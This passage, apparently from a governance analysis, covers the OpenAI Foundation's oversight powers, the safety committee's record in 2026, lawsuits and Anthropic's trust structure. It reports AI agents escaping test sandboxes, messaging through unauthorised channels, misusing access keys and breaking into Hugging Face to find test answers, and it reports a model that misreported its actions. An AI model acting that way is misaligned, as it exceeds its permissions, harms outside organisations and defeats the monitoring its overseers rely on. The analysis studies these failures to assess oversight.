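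Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen went further than the coalition. He called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). He was right that legal power matters little if nobody uses it, but he overstated his case even in October 2025. The board had dismissed Altman two years earlier, although it was unable to keep him out. Kolter's later testimony about delayed releases is further evidence against Weissman's claim.

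Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, said in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* that the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee, but that its value would depend on who served on the committee, how active they were and how close they were to OpenAI. Steven Adler, who used to lead a product safety team at OpenAI, told the same outlet that the committee needed more independence. Christiano's appointment has since helped with that. The Foundation is still weaker outside safety, where its only strong tool is to replace directors, a drastic response to a disagreement about prices or advertising.

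### What would survive a stock market listing?

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. A listing would bring in new owners of ordinary shares but would not by itself cancel the Class N shares or the company's contracts with the Foundation.

| Power | Where it rests | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing and removing directors | Certificate, through the Class N shares | The Foundation's consent, or its decision to give up the shares |
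| Consent to major changes | Certificate | The same |
| Mission-only rule for safety | Certificate | An amendment that the Foundation approves |
| Committee's approval right | Unpublished contract | Unknown |
| Free staff and technology | Support and Services Agreement, unpublished | The Foundation's written consent |

The committee's approval right is the least certain to last, because the contract that grants it could contain an expiry date or a clause about a stock market listing. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both this right and the Class N powers will continue. However, OpenAI must send California any material amendments to the contract.

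The Foundation is more likely to give up powers by agreement than to lose them by accident. Banks selling the shares in a public listing might say that investors would pay more if the committee could not stop a release, or if ordinary stockholders could elect some directors. To keep these powers, the Foundation's board would have to refuse, but nine of its eleven members would also be responsible for the success of the listing.

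A listing could also affect the stockholders' power to remove directors. If OpenAI Group issued new shares equal to a tenth of the enlarged company, the Foundation would have about 20%, Microsoft 22% and everyone else 58%, which is less than the two-thirds needed to remove directors. But if Microsoft later sold its stake on the market, the other holders would have about 80% and could remove directors without the Foundation's votes. Small shareholders seldom vote together, so a campaign would probably need the support of the large investment funds.

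## Did the safety committee's oversight work in 2026?

The best evidence that the Safety and Security Committee uses its powers is the sworn testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter. On 12 May 2026 he told the jury in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model. He said it had also held models back many other times by asking for information or more data before its final review. Not For Private Gain (2026), citing the trial transcript, adds that he reported no pushback from the company.

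Kolter's testimony gives some support to the stronger reading of the committee's "effective approval right", because it suggests that launches wait for the committee. If OpenAI could release a model whenever the committee had not objected, a request for more data would not necessarily have delayed anything.

The public does not know which models the committee delayed, when, for how long or why. A week's wait for one missing test and a three-month wait over a serious danger would both count as delays. The lack of pushback from OpenAI's executives could mean that they accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has never asked them for a major concession.

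These delays all concerned releases. When OpenAI gave the committee its powers, it promised that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, as Peters reported for The Verge in September 2024. But OpenAI's most serious failure of 2026 involved a model that it never intended to release.

### From the first signs to the disclosure

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what they can reach. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, agents escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel they were not supposed to have, and around 700 took part in the attack. An internal research model did most of the damage, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

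The table draws on OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, both published on 26 August 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI is known to have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training, which were meant to work separately, began leaving each other messages | Nobody |
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team, which saw both the messages and the internet access |
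| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in a hacking test | On-call staff, who advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal service. Staff repaired it, and hacking tests resumed | Security staff, who found that agents had gained administrator access |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Nobody |
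| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | Staff who contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe |
| 19–20 July | A new alarm led OpenAI to stop the tests and connect its agents to the attack | Security staff, then senior executives |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part | The committee, according to OpenAI |

Eight weeks passed between the internal team's observation and the public disclosure. OpenAI later gave 25 May as the date it discovered the agents' messages. According to Financial Express, it learned the same day that one model had used somebody's access key without authorisation and another had put a file on the internet without the user's knowledge. By late May, people at OpenAI had evidence that models were getting round their restrictions in more than one way.

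On 27 June, on-call staff knew that agents in the test were using an internal service as a message board. By OpenAI's account, the leaders who handled that service's crash eight days later did not know this. They closed the weaknesses they had found and let testing resume, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. If the finding did not reach these leaders, it probably did not reach the safety committee's part-time directors either.

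OpenAI has said that, in hindsight, it should have acted sooner on some of the early signals. It first saw the July incident mainly as a "security issue". That label probably affected who heard about the incident, because engineers can patch a software weakness by themselves. A model that repeatedly evades its restrictions raises the harder question of whether to keep training it, which is the kind of question the committee exists to consider.

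An OpenAI employee told *TIME* that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that the company always tried to patch the holes, according to The Decoder. Reuters' sources said, according to the same article, that OpenAI often ran several tests at once and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states cited such reports when they wrote to Altman that OpenAI had been on notice of the risks. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an inquiry in September, called the company's handling of the test "reckless", Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports.

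### The employees' warnings

On 29 September *The New York Times* published *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, an investigation by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman based partly on internal messages the reporters had seen. It reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

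In the full article, which DT Next carries, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety problems. He also said it recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some of its AI development. The article does not quote him as disputing the emails. *The New York Times* is suing OpenAI over copyright, and its sources were anonymous, but the written messages are fairly strong evidence for the central claim.

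OpenAI's own findings strengthen the employees' complaint. The company had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on the tests that led to the break-in. It later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The employees had complained about the kind of gap that let the attack go unnoticed, but nobody has published their emails, so outsiders cannot tell whether they mentioned this particular test.

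Employees told the reporters that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that Altman was not closely involved. The article does not identify the executives who received the emails or indicate that anyone forwarded the emails to the committee.

Internal channels are of limited use if reports go no further than the people who set the schedule. California's frontier AI law offered a way around this by providing for anonymous reports to directors, but an email to an executive does not count as one. The mission-only rule would not have helped either, because there is no sign that this decision reached any director except perhaps Altman.

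Outsiders who reported weaknesses had mixed experiences. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about the committee's part

OpenAI first mentioned the committee in connection with the incident on 21 July, when it announced that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on the strict new controls in its research systems and their impact (OpenAI, 2026). It had linked its agents to the attack only a day earlier, so "regularly" probably described planned briefings more than past ones. The statement was about the new controls and does not show what the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs.

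Three days later an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". On 28 July the company said it would go through the completed review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI has not said whether it has done so or what the committee concluded.

OpenAI's August summary does not mention the committee. In it, OpenAI announced clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These rules would probably have stopped the test on 27 June. But the summary includes no rule on when the committee must be told of an incident, and according to the technical report, the response teams report to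 "executive leadership".

The committee does not appear to have commented publicly on the incident. When the three researchers OpenAI had dismissed wrote to the committee in October, the company replied publicly. Board committees usually let management speak for them, so the silence does not prove that this one was idle. But it does mean that, apart from Kolter's testimony, which he gave before the break-in, nearly everything the public knows about the committee's supervision of OpenAI's managers comes from those managers.

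### The release of Astra

OpenAI faced its next big safety decision within weeks. On 7 August it said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its Preparedness Framework required. Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but another model from the same family had obtained administrator access inside OpenAI's systems on 19 July.

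OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks and restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. Two days before the restart, OpenAI had written that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models were behaving as intended. If this was the same run, someone decided within two days that the evidence was good enough. OpenAI has not said whether the committee reviewed that decision.

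On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra later that month. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company withheld the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, near the end of September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* reported that OpenAI did not say whether it would continue testing the model internally.

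OpenAI slowed a dangerous model and held back a deceptive one, as a working safety committee would want. But company staff announced and explained both decisions, and the public record doesn't show whether the committee insisted on them, approved what managers proposed, or merely heard about them.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its latest description of the process, stated that the company's decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. This could be loose drafting, but read literally, it makes the committee's oversight optional, which would be hard to reconcile with an approval right.

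The same document divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. This is an improvement because even models that OpenAI uses only internally now have to pass a review. But the July break-in happened during research, before any such review would have been due. For that stage OpenAI relies mainly on better sandboxes and monitoring. In late September it disclosed that its latest model had got through these new safeguards and reached the internet, and it paused training of its most advanced models again.

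### A small committee with an old rulebook

For most of 2026 the committee had four members, whom The Decoder lists as Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Paul Christiano joined in September. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are dual directors, so three of the five current members also help to run the company that the committee oversees.

All five committee members serve part-time. Kolter told the Associated Press that their remit covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", and the examples in Fortune (2025) range from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage people's mental health. Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial, report that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. If each committee member gave ten hours a month, the committee would have 50 hours a month to examine what those employees produce in roughly 32,000 hours.

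The committee needs staff because its members cannot read everything themselves. As of September, the Foundation had no known oversight staff. It had made its first full-time hires only in March 2026 and was then planning to recruit an executive director to oversee grantmaking, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). It is not public whether the committee borrows staff from OpenAI Group.

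OpenAI's safety staff have also been changing. The head of safety systems announced his departure in July, days before the attack on Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI later moved that team's work on biological and cyber risks into the groups that build the systems. The article gives a good argument that warnings can be filed and forgotten in a central risk team, while analysts who sit with the engineers know the models better. But the change also makes oversight harder for the committee, because it can no longer put its questions to a single team and the analysts now work for people who want their systems to succeed.

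The Preparedness Framework, which the committee worked from, was also out of date. OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year but last revised it in April 2025. By September 2026 it still did not mention that OpenAI had become two organisations, or that the committee could require safeguards and halt releases.

OpenAI's framework listed no safeguards for a model at the Critical level because the company had intended to add them before any model reached it, but Astra reached it before they were added. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI therefore improvised the safeguards under pressure. OpenAI partly conceded the point on 18 August, when it wrote that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring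 at about 20%.

No written standard covered a model like Astra, so the committee's judgement mattered more for its release than for any earlier one. Unless the committee had its own analysts to help it set a standard, it would have had to rely largely on the company's proposal.

OpenAI could partly make up for the committee's lack of staff by requiring employees to tell Kolter within a day whenever a model reaches the internet or another system without permission. This rule would have required them to report the late May observation more than six weeks before the break-in. The committee would not have needed technical staff to ask why the training was continuing.

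### A reporting system and a response to warnings

The Foundation's directors almost certainly have the reporting system for releases that Delaware's oversight duty requires. They have a committee devoted to safety, and its chair has testified that it questions the information it receives. The boards of Blue Bell and Boeing allegedly had nothing comparable.

It is less clear that any oversight system covered training and internal testing. Losing control of a model is about as central a risk for an AI developer as listeria was for the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Some staff knew of the warning signs for weeks, and Blue Bell's managers had also known of warning signs. The Foundation's minutes could show whether the committee received regular reports on training incidents, but they are not public. Even if the committee received no such reports, a court would probably find that its oversight system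 was incomplete, not missing, and directors are rarely liable for an incomplete system.

Directors can be at fault for failing to respond to warnings only if they knew of them. No public evidence indicates that the committee knew about the events of May and June or the employees' emails. By 21 July, it did know about the attack. OpenAI then stopped the tests, paused much of its development and tightened its monitoring, and the committee oversaw the review. The McDonald's case shows that a response does not have to succeed, so the failure of the new safeguards in September would not by itself mean that the directors breached their duties.

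The executives who received the emails are in a weaker position, because officers have their own oversight duty and the emails are evidence of what they knew. A claimant would still have to prove bad faith, and the executives could answer that they honestly judged the risk to be small at the time. They would find it harder to argue that this was a lawful business risk and therefore outside the duty, since breaking into another company's servers would normally be a crime if a person did it deliberately.

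Whatever a court decided, the committee's oversight of testing does not seem to have worked before July. If nobody told the committee about the earlier escapes, the reporting system failed. If somebody did, the committee either let the tests continue or objected without effect. It may have asked sensible questions and accepted reassuring answers, which would be forgivable, but no evidence of such questions has become public.

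### The annual mission report

OpenAI could fill these gaps in the report that the California agreement requires OpenAI Group to publish at least once a year to demonstrate its progress towards the mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring. OpenAI had not published one by early September, and it is unclear whether it has since.

Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose the dates of the committee's delays and the reasons for them, what the committee heard about each safety incident and how it responded, and what money and staff it has. The group also wants to know whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Most of this would reveal no trade secrets. Some details of the delays might be sensitive, but OpenAI could disclose how many there were and how long they lasted.

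The agreement assigns the report to OpenAI Group, not the Foundation, so the company will be describing how well its own supervisor performs. The committee could write the part on oversight itself, and the published terms don't prevent it from issuing a separate report. The attorneys general may already know more than the public, because the agreement requires the leaders of both organisations to meet them regularly.

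## Who can hold the directors to account?

If the OpenAI Foundation's directors neglected their duties, very few people could take them to court. Stockholders brought the cases against the boards of Blue Bell and Boeing, suing on behalf of companies they partly owned. The Foundation has no stockholders. The Delaware Department of Justice says its beneficiaries are "all of humanity", but courts do not let people sue a charity's directors merely because they are among its beneficiaries.

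### Donors, fellow directors and attorneys general

Donors can rarely sue either. The Carl J. Herzog Foundation gave the University of Bridgeport a grant of up to $250,000 for scholarships in medical subjects, and the university used it for nursing students until it closed its nursing school in 1991. The foundation sued to have the money used as it intended. Connecticut's Supreme Court ruled in 1997 that the foundation could not sue, because it had not reserved that right when it made the gift.

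This rule protects charities from lawsuits by every donor who dislikes a decision. A donor can avoid the rule by including a right of enforcement in the terms of the gift or, in some states, by giving the money in trust for a stated purpose.

A director who believes her colleagues are breaching their duties may have no right to sue them. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let a director sue on his company's behalf because he owned no shares in it. That case concerned a business, so the rule for charity directors is less certain, but Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano could not be sure a court would hear a claim against the other nine directors.

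Enforcement therefore falls mainly to state attorneys general, who can ask a court to block a charity's transaction, recover its money or remove its directors. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of charities incorporated there. California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, wherever they are incorporated. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and operates in California, so it answers to both.

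Everyone else has to petition the attorneys general. In April 2025, more than fifty organisations asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to halt OpenAI's conversion (Economic Security Project, *Over 50 Organizations Call on CA AG Rob Bonta*, 2025). In May 2026, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked him to revisit his agreement with OpenAI because of evidence from Elon Musk's trial (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). Bonta was free to refuse both requests.

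### The tax authority

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can act if insiders take a charity's money. Suppose the Foundation bought shares from one of its directors for $10 million more than they were worth. The director would owe a tax of $2.5 million, and another $20 million if he did not pay the excess back. Directors who knowingly approved the purchase would owe at most $20,000 between them.

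The IRS can also cancel a charity's tax exemption, but doing so mostly hurts the charity. Experts and advocates told CalMatters in October 2025 that details of the restructuring could revive worries about OpenAI misusing its exemption. The public would probably not know if the IRS were looking into this, because tax law keeps IRS examinations confidential. The IRS also has no authority over whether a model is safe to release.

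### Stockholders of OpenAI Group

Investors can sue OpenAI Group's directors for failing to balance profit against the mission, but section 367 of Delaware's corporation law requires those suing to own together at least 2% of the shares. That is about $17 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. If OpenAI Group were listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million would be enough, so many more investors could sue.

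It is unclear whether shareholders would sue to defend the mission. Most investors want a return, and they are more likely to complain that the directors gave up too much profit than too little. The public cannot sue, because the directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to people who merely have an interest in its public benefit. The Foundation owns enough shares to sue, but nine of its eleven directors are also directors of the company, so they would be suing themselves.

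It is also unclear whether the 2% threshold in section 367 applies to suits over the mission-only rule for safety decisions, because that section covers suits about balancing.

### Why directors rarely pay

Even if someone sued the directors and won, the directors would probably not have to pay damages out of their own money. If a court found that they had sold the Foundation's warrant for $1 billion too little, but had merely been careless, a clause in the Foundation's certificate could excuse them from paying, since Delaware allows such clauses for charities as well as businesses.

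The clause would not help directors who sold the warrant cheaply as a favour to OpenAI Group. The Foundation could not reimburse them for damages they owed to it, though it could cover their legal costs if they had acted in good faith. It could also buy them insurance against those damages. Such policies usually exclude deliberate fraud, but the exclusion often applies only after a final court ruling, and most cases settle before then.

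OpenAI Group's directors have an extra protection. If a director without a conflict of interest fails to balance competing interests properly, the usual clause excusing directors from damages can still cover her. Her failure does not count as disloyalty under that clause unless the company's certificate provides otherwise.

In 2006, the legal scholars Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner reported finding 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of US public companies had paid out of their own pockets. Protecting directors from damages is reasonable, since few people would take a part-time board seat if one careless vote could bankrupt them. But it means that the fear of damages does little to make directors careful. A court order that blocks or reverses a decision is a more realistic threat, and the protections against damages do not prevent one.

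### *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk's lawsuit was the most serious attempt by a private person to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and in 2024 he sued it, Altman and Greg Brockman for breach of charitable trust and for unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure unwound (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

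Musk's right to sue depended on what he had agreed with the other founders. If his gifts had created a charitable trust, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was inclined to block the conversion that OpenAI was then planning. Without such a trust, he had no standing, according to Fortune (2025). Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that in March 2025 she called the question "a toss-up" and refused to stop the conversion before trial. She still offered an early trial because of the public interest at stake.

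OpenAI tried to end Musk's case before trial. On 15 January 2026 the judge ruled that the claims of charitable trust, unjust enrichment and fraud could go ahead (MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026)). She considered the evidence unclear, but Musk claimed to have attached two terms to his gifts, that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit. She also rejected OpenAI's argument that he could not sue because he had donated through an intermediary, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

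The nine jurors were advisory, so the judge made the final decision. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, they found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They found that any harm to him came before the cut-off dates for his three claims, which International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022. Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding the same day and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.

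Musk called the outcome a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. He would probably struggle, because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. It is unclear whether he has filed the appeal. An appeal reported in July concerned a separate case, in which his company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

So no court has decided whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI broke the trust's terms, or whether Altman and Brockman enriched themselves at the charity's expense. Even if Musk had won, the case might have established little about the board as a whole, because the judge had removed a claim of breach of fiduciary duty in May 2025.

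The case is discouraging for other donors. OpenAI changed gradually, and a donor who waits to see how serious such a change becomes can lose the right to object. Few donors could have paid for a lawsuit like this one. Musk also owned a competitor, so OpenAI could plausibly accuse him of wanting to sabotage it. But the case forced witnesses to testify under oath, and it put Altman's outside investments and the board's private disagreements on the public record, which neither attorney general had done.

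### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

The 2025 agreement gave the California Attorney General some rights beyond those he has over other charities. The table shows the main ones.

| Paragraph | What California gets | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | Meetings with members of a Foundation board committee twice a year and with OpenAI Group's senior managers every quarter, or more often if needed | The state relies on OpenAI for the information |
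| 19 | 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, weaker Class N shares or a headquarters outside California | No veto |
| 20 | Outside experts, at the Foundation's expense | Only for reviewing matters that require notice under paragraph 19 |
| 24 | A forum for disputes, the San Francisco Superior Court | The state must still prove its case |

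Three weeks is not long, given that Delaware took more than a year to review the 2025 restructuring, but the period doesn't start until the notice is complete, and California can demand more information. Bonta could also ask a court to block the change during that time. In Delaware, Kathy Jennings secured advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

These rights are better suited to a merger or a change to the certificate than to a safety failure. Paragraph 19 does not require OpenAI to tell the state that its agents have escaped from a test, and the Foundation does not have to pay for experts to investigate such an escape.

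Bonta agreed not to object to the original deal on the condition that OpenAI had not left out any material facts, and he reserved all his rights. If he found that OpenAI had misled him, he could argue that his promise no longer bound him. But reversing the restructuring would be very hard now that investors have committed another $122 billion.

### Delaware's subpoena and California's lawsuit

Both attorneys general began using their investigative powers after the Hugging Face break-in. Bonta announced an investigation in September 2026 and served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on 30 September. Baker (2026) reported on 2 November, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that Delaware had also served one.

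On 16 November Bonta, the California Attorney General, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco. He accuses them of violating California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about their safety practices and letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. He also alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with the rights of a whole community. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

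The lawyers also write that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The lawyers complain that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

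California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far larger if it counted a separate violation for every user who saw a misleading statement. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models would probably matter more than the penalties.

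OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He told the Associated Press that since the break-in OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) supports his point about other companies, noting that Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems hacked into places they should not have. That does not answer the charge that OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper monitoring. Pusateri also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, which is hard to reconcile with the state's account of the subpoenas. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

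### A lawsuit about a business, not a charity

Neither claim depends on charity law. The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute. In the opening paragraphs, the state's lawyers describe OpenAI as "a leading artificial intelligence business" and do not mention the Foundation's charitable purpose or the California agreement. Because the Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful business practice, they could also use it to argue that OpenAI broke charity law. But International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists the violations as misleading statements and unauthorised access.

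The state has sued the Foundation as a wrongdoer but has not named any director as a defendant. So a judge could rule against both organisations without considering what the Safety and Security Committee knew or whether its members did their duty. Any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of charitable money, which the attorney general is supposed to protect.

Bonta may still have chosen the better case. Under charity law, he would probably have had to prove gross negligence or bad faith, because courts defer to boards. He does not have to prove either to show that a business misled the public. A charity-law claim might also have drawn attention to his approval of the restructuring a year earlier. Because the Foundation is a defendant, his lawyers can ask the court to make it produce records, possibly including the committee's minutes. If these showed that directors had ignored warnings,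 he could bring a charity-law case later.

### How well can attorneys general monitor an AI developer?

Attorneys general have advantages that nobody else outside OpenAI has. They can sue without owning shares or having a gift agreement, they can demand documents before filing a case, and they gain nothing when OpenAI's share price rises. They have also changed what OpenAI does. The company dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control after Jennings and Bonta pressed it to, and it gave Bonta's office a count of incidents it had not made public.

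They are much less suited to regular supervision. OpenAI staff noticed agents evading their restrictions in late May 2026, but California did not announce an investigation until September, after OpenAI had finished its own technical report. Under the agreement, OpenAI Group's managers should have been available for at least two quarterly meetings before the May warnings. If those meetings took place, they did not prevent the break-in, and the state would have heard only what the managers knew and chose to tell it.

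Their offices also have limited staff and expertise. Eight of Bonta's lawyers appear on the complaint, and they have to oppose one of the world's most valuable private companies. Judging whether a sandbox was secure takes engineers who understand advanced models. The states could hire independent engineers, but California would have to pay for them itself.

Politics can push attorneys general toward leniency or toward suing. AI investment has helped move California's budget from deficit to surplus, and half of that investment is linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The agreement contains several passages about jobs and tax revenue, as well as OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in the state, all of which have little to do with whether AI benefits humanity. Bonta sued anyway, which suggests that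 the state's financial interests did not determine his decision. But suing an unpopular company can also win an elected official votes. Bonta's successor might also care less about OpenAI.

The attorneys general are therefore a useful check on large changes to OpenAI's structure, which they get notice of, and on failures serious enough to become public. To catch problems earlier, they would need to hear about safety incidents as they happen. Bonta could ask OpenAI to extend paragraphs 19 and 20 to any test in which agents reach outside systems. OpenAI would then have to notify the state promptly about these tests and pay for technical experts the state chooses. OpenAI would have to agree to the extension, but Bonta could make it a condition of settling the lawsuit.

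## Do other AI developers arrange oversight better?

State attorneys general can supervise OpenAI's governance because a charity controls the company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has no controlling charity. Its seven founders previously worked at OpenAI, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote most of OpenAI's Charter, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he said it could not.

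### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They elect some of the company's directors but do not run the company.

Anthropic chose the original trustees, including Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes the later rules: trustees serve for one year, and the sitting trustees choose new ones after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive.

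When Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined the Trust in 2026, the only original trustee left of the five was its chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity. Anthropic listed the other trustees as Richard Fontaine, whose field is national security, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose field is law. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, says the trustees seem better equipped to judge foreign policy and economic disruption than the risk of losing control of AI. The trustees could make up for this by electing directors who understand that risk, but the outsiders they had elected by April 2026 ran or had founded ordinary businesses, such as Netflix and the drug company Novartis.

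Trustees own no Anthropic shares, and the company pays them only for their time. The Trust itself holds a single Class T share, which elects directors but pays no dividends. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, grows richer when OpenAI's share price rises.

The Trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two and then three, as certain dates passed or the company raised certain sums. By April 2026 it had elected four of seven, a majority. But Fried and Reiter count Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, among those four, so outsiders chosen by the Trust held only three seats. One of those outsiders, Jay Kreps, left in May.

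Under the rules in force before Anthropic listed its shares, the company had to give the Trust five days' notice of certain major transactions. OpenAI gives California's attorney general 21 days' notice of comparable changes. Fried and Reiter's paper is inconsistent on whether the Trust can veto a change to Anthropic's stated public benefit.

A large enough majority of stockholders can also amend the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's legal advisers called this a "failsafe", and Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch", since stockholders could presumably use it to remove the trustees and the directors those trustees elected. The required majority rises over time, and Anthropic had not published the figure by May 2026.

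The Trust is not a charity, so attorneys general do not supervise it as they do the OpenAI Foundation. Its terms instead allow groups of large, long-standing stockholders to enforce it. These stockholders are unlikely to sue the trustees for being too soft on the company.

### What the stock market listing changed

Just before listing its shares in November 2026, Anthropic gave its founders a new form of control. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a company made up of the seven founders holds one Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, so any four can decide. Fried and Reiter estimated earlier in the year that each founder owned slightly less than 2% of Anthropic. By that estimate, the founders control more than half of the votes on most matters while owning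 about an eighth of Anthropic's value, or less.

The listing also reduced the Trust's control over the board. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the Trust now elects three of the seven directors by itself. Stockholders elect another three, and the founders have most of the votes. The Trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, must consent before that director can be appointed or removed.

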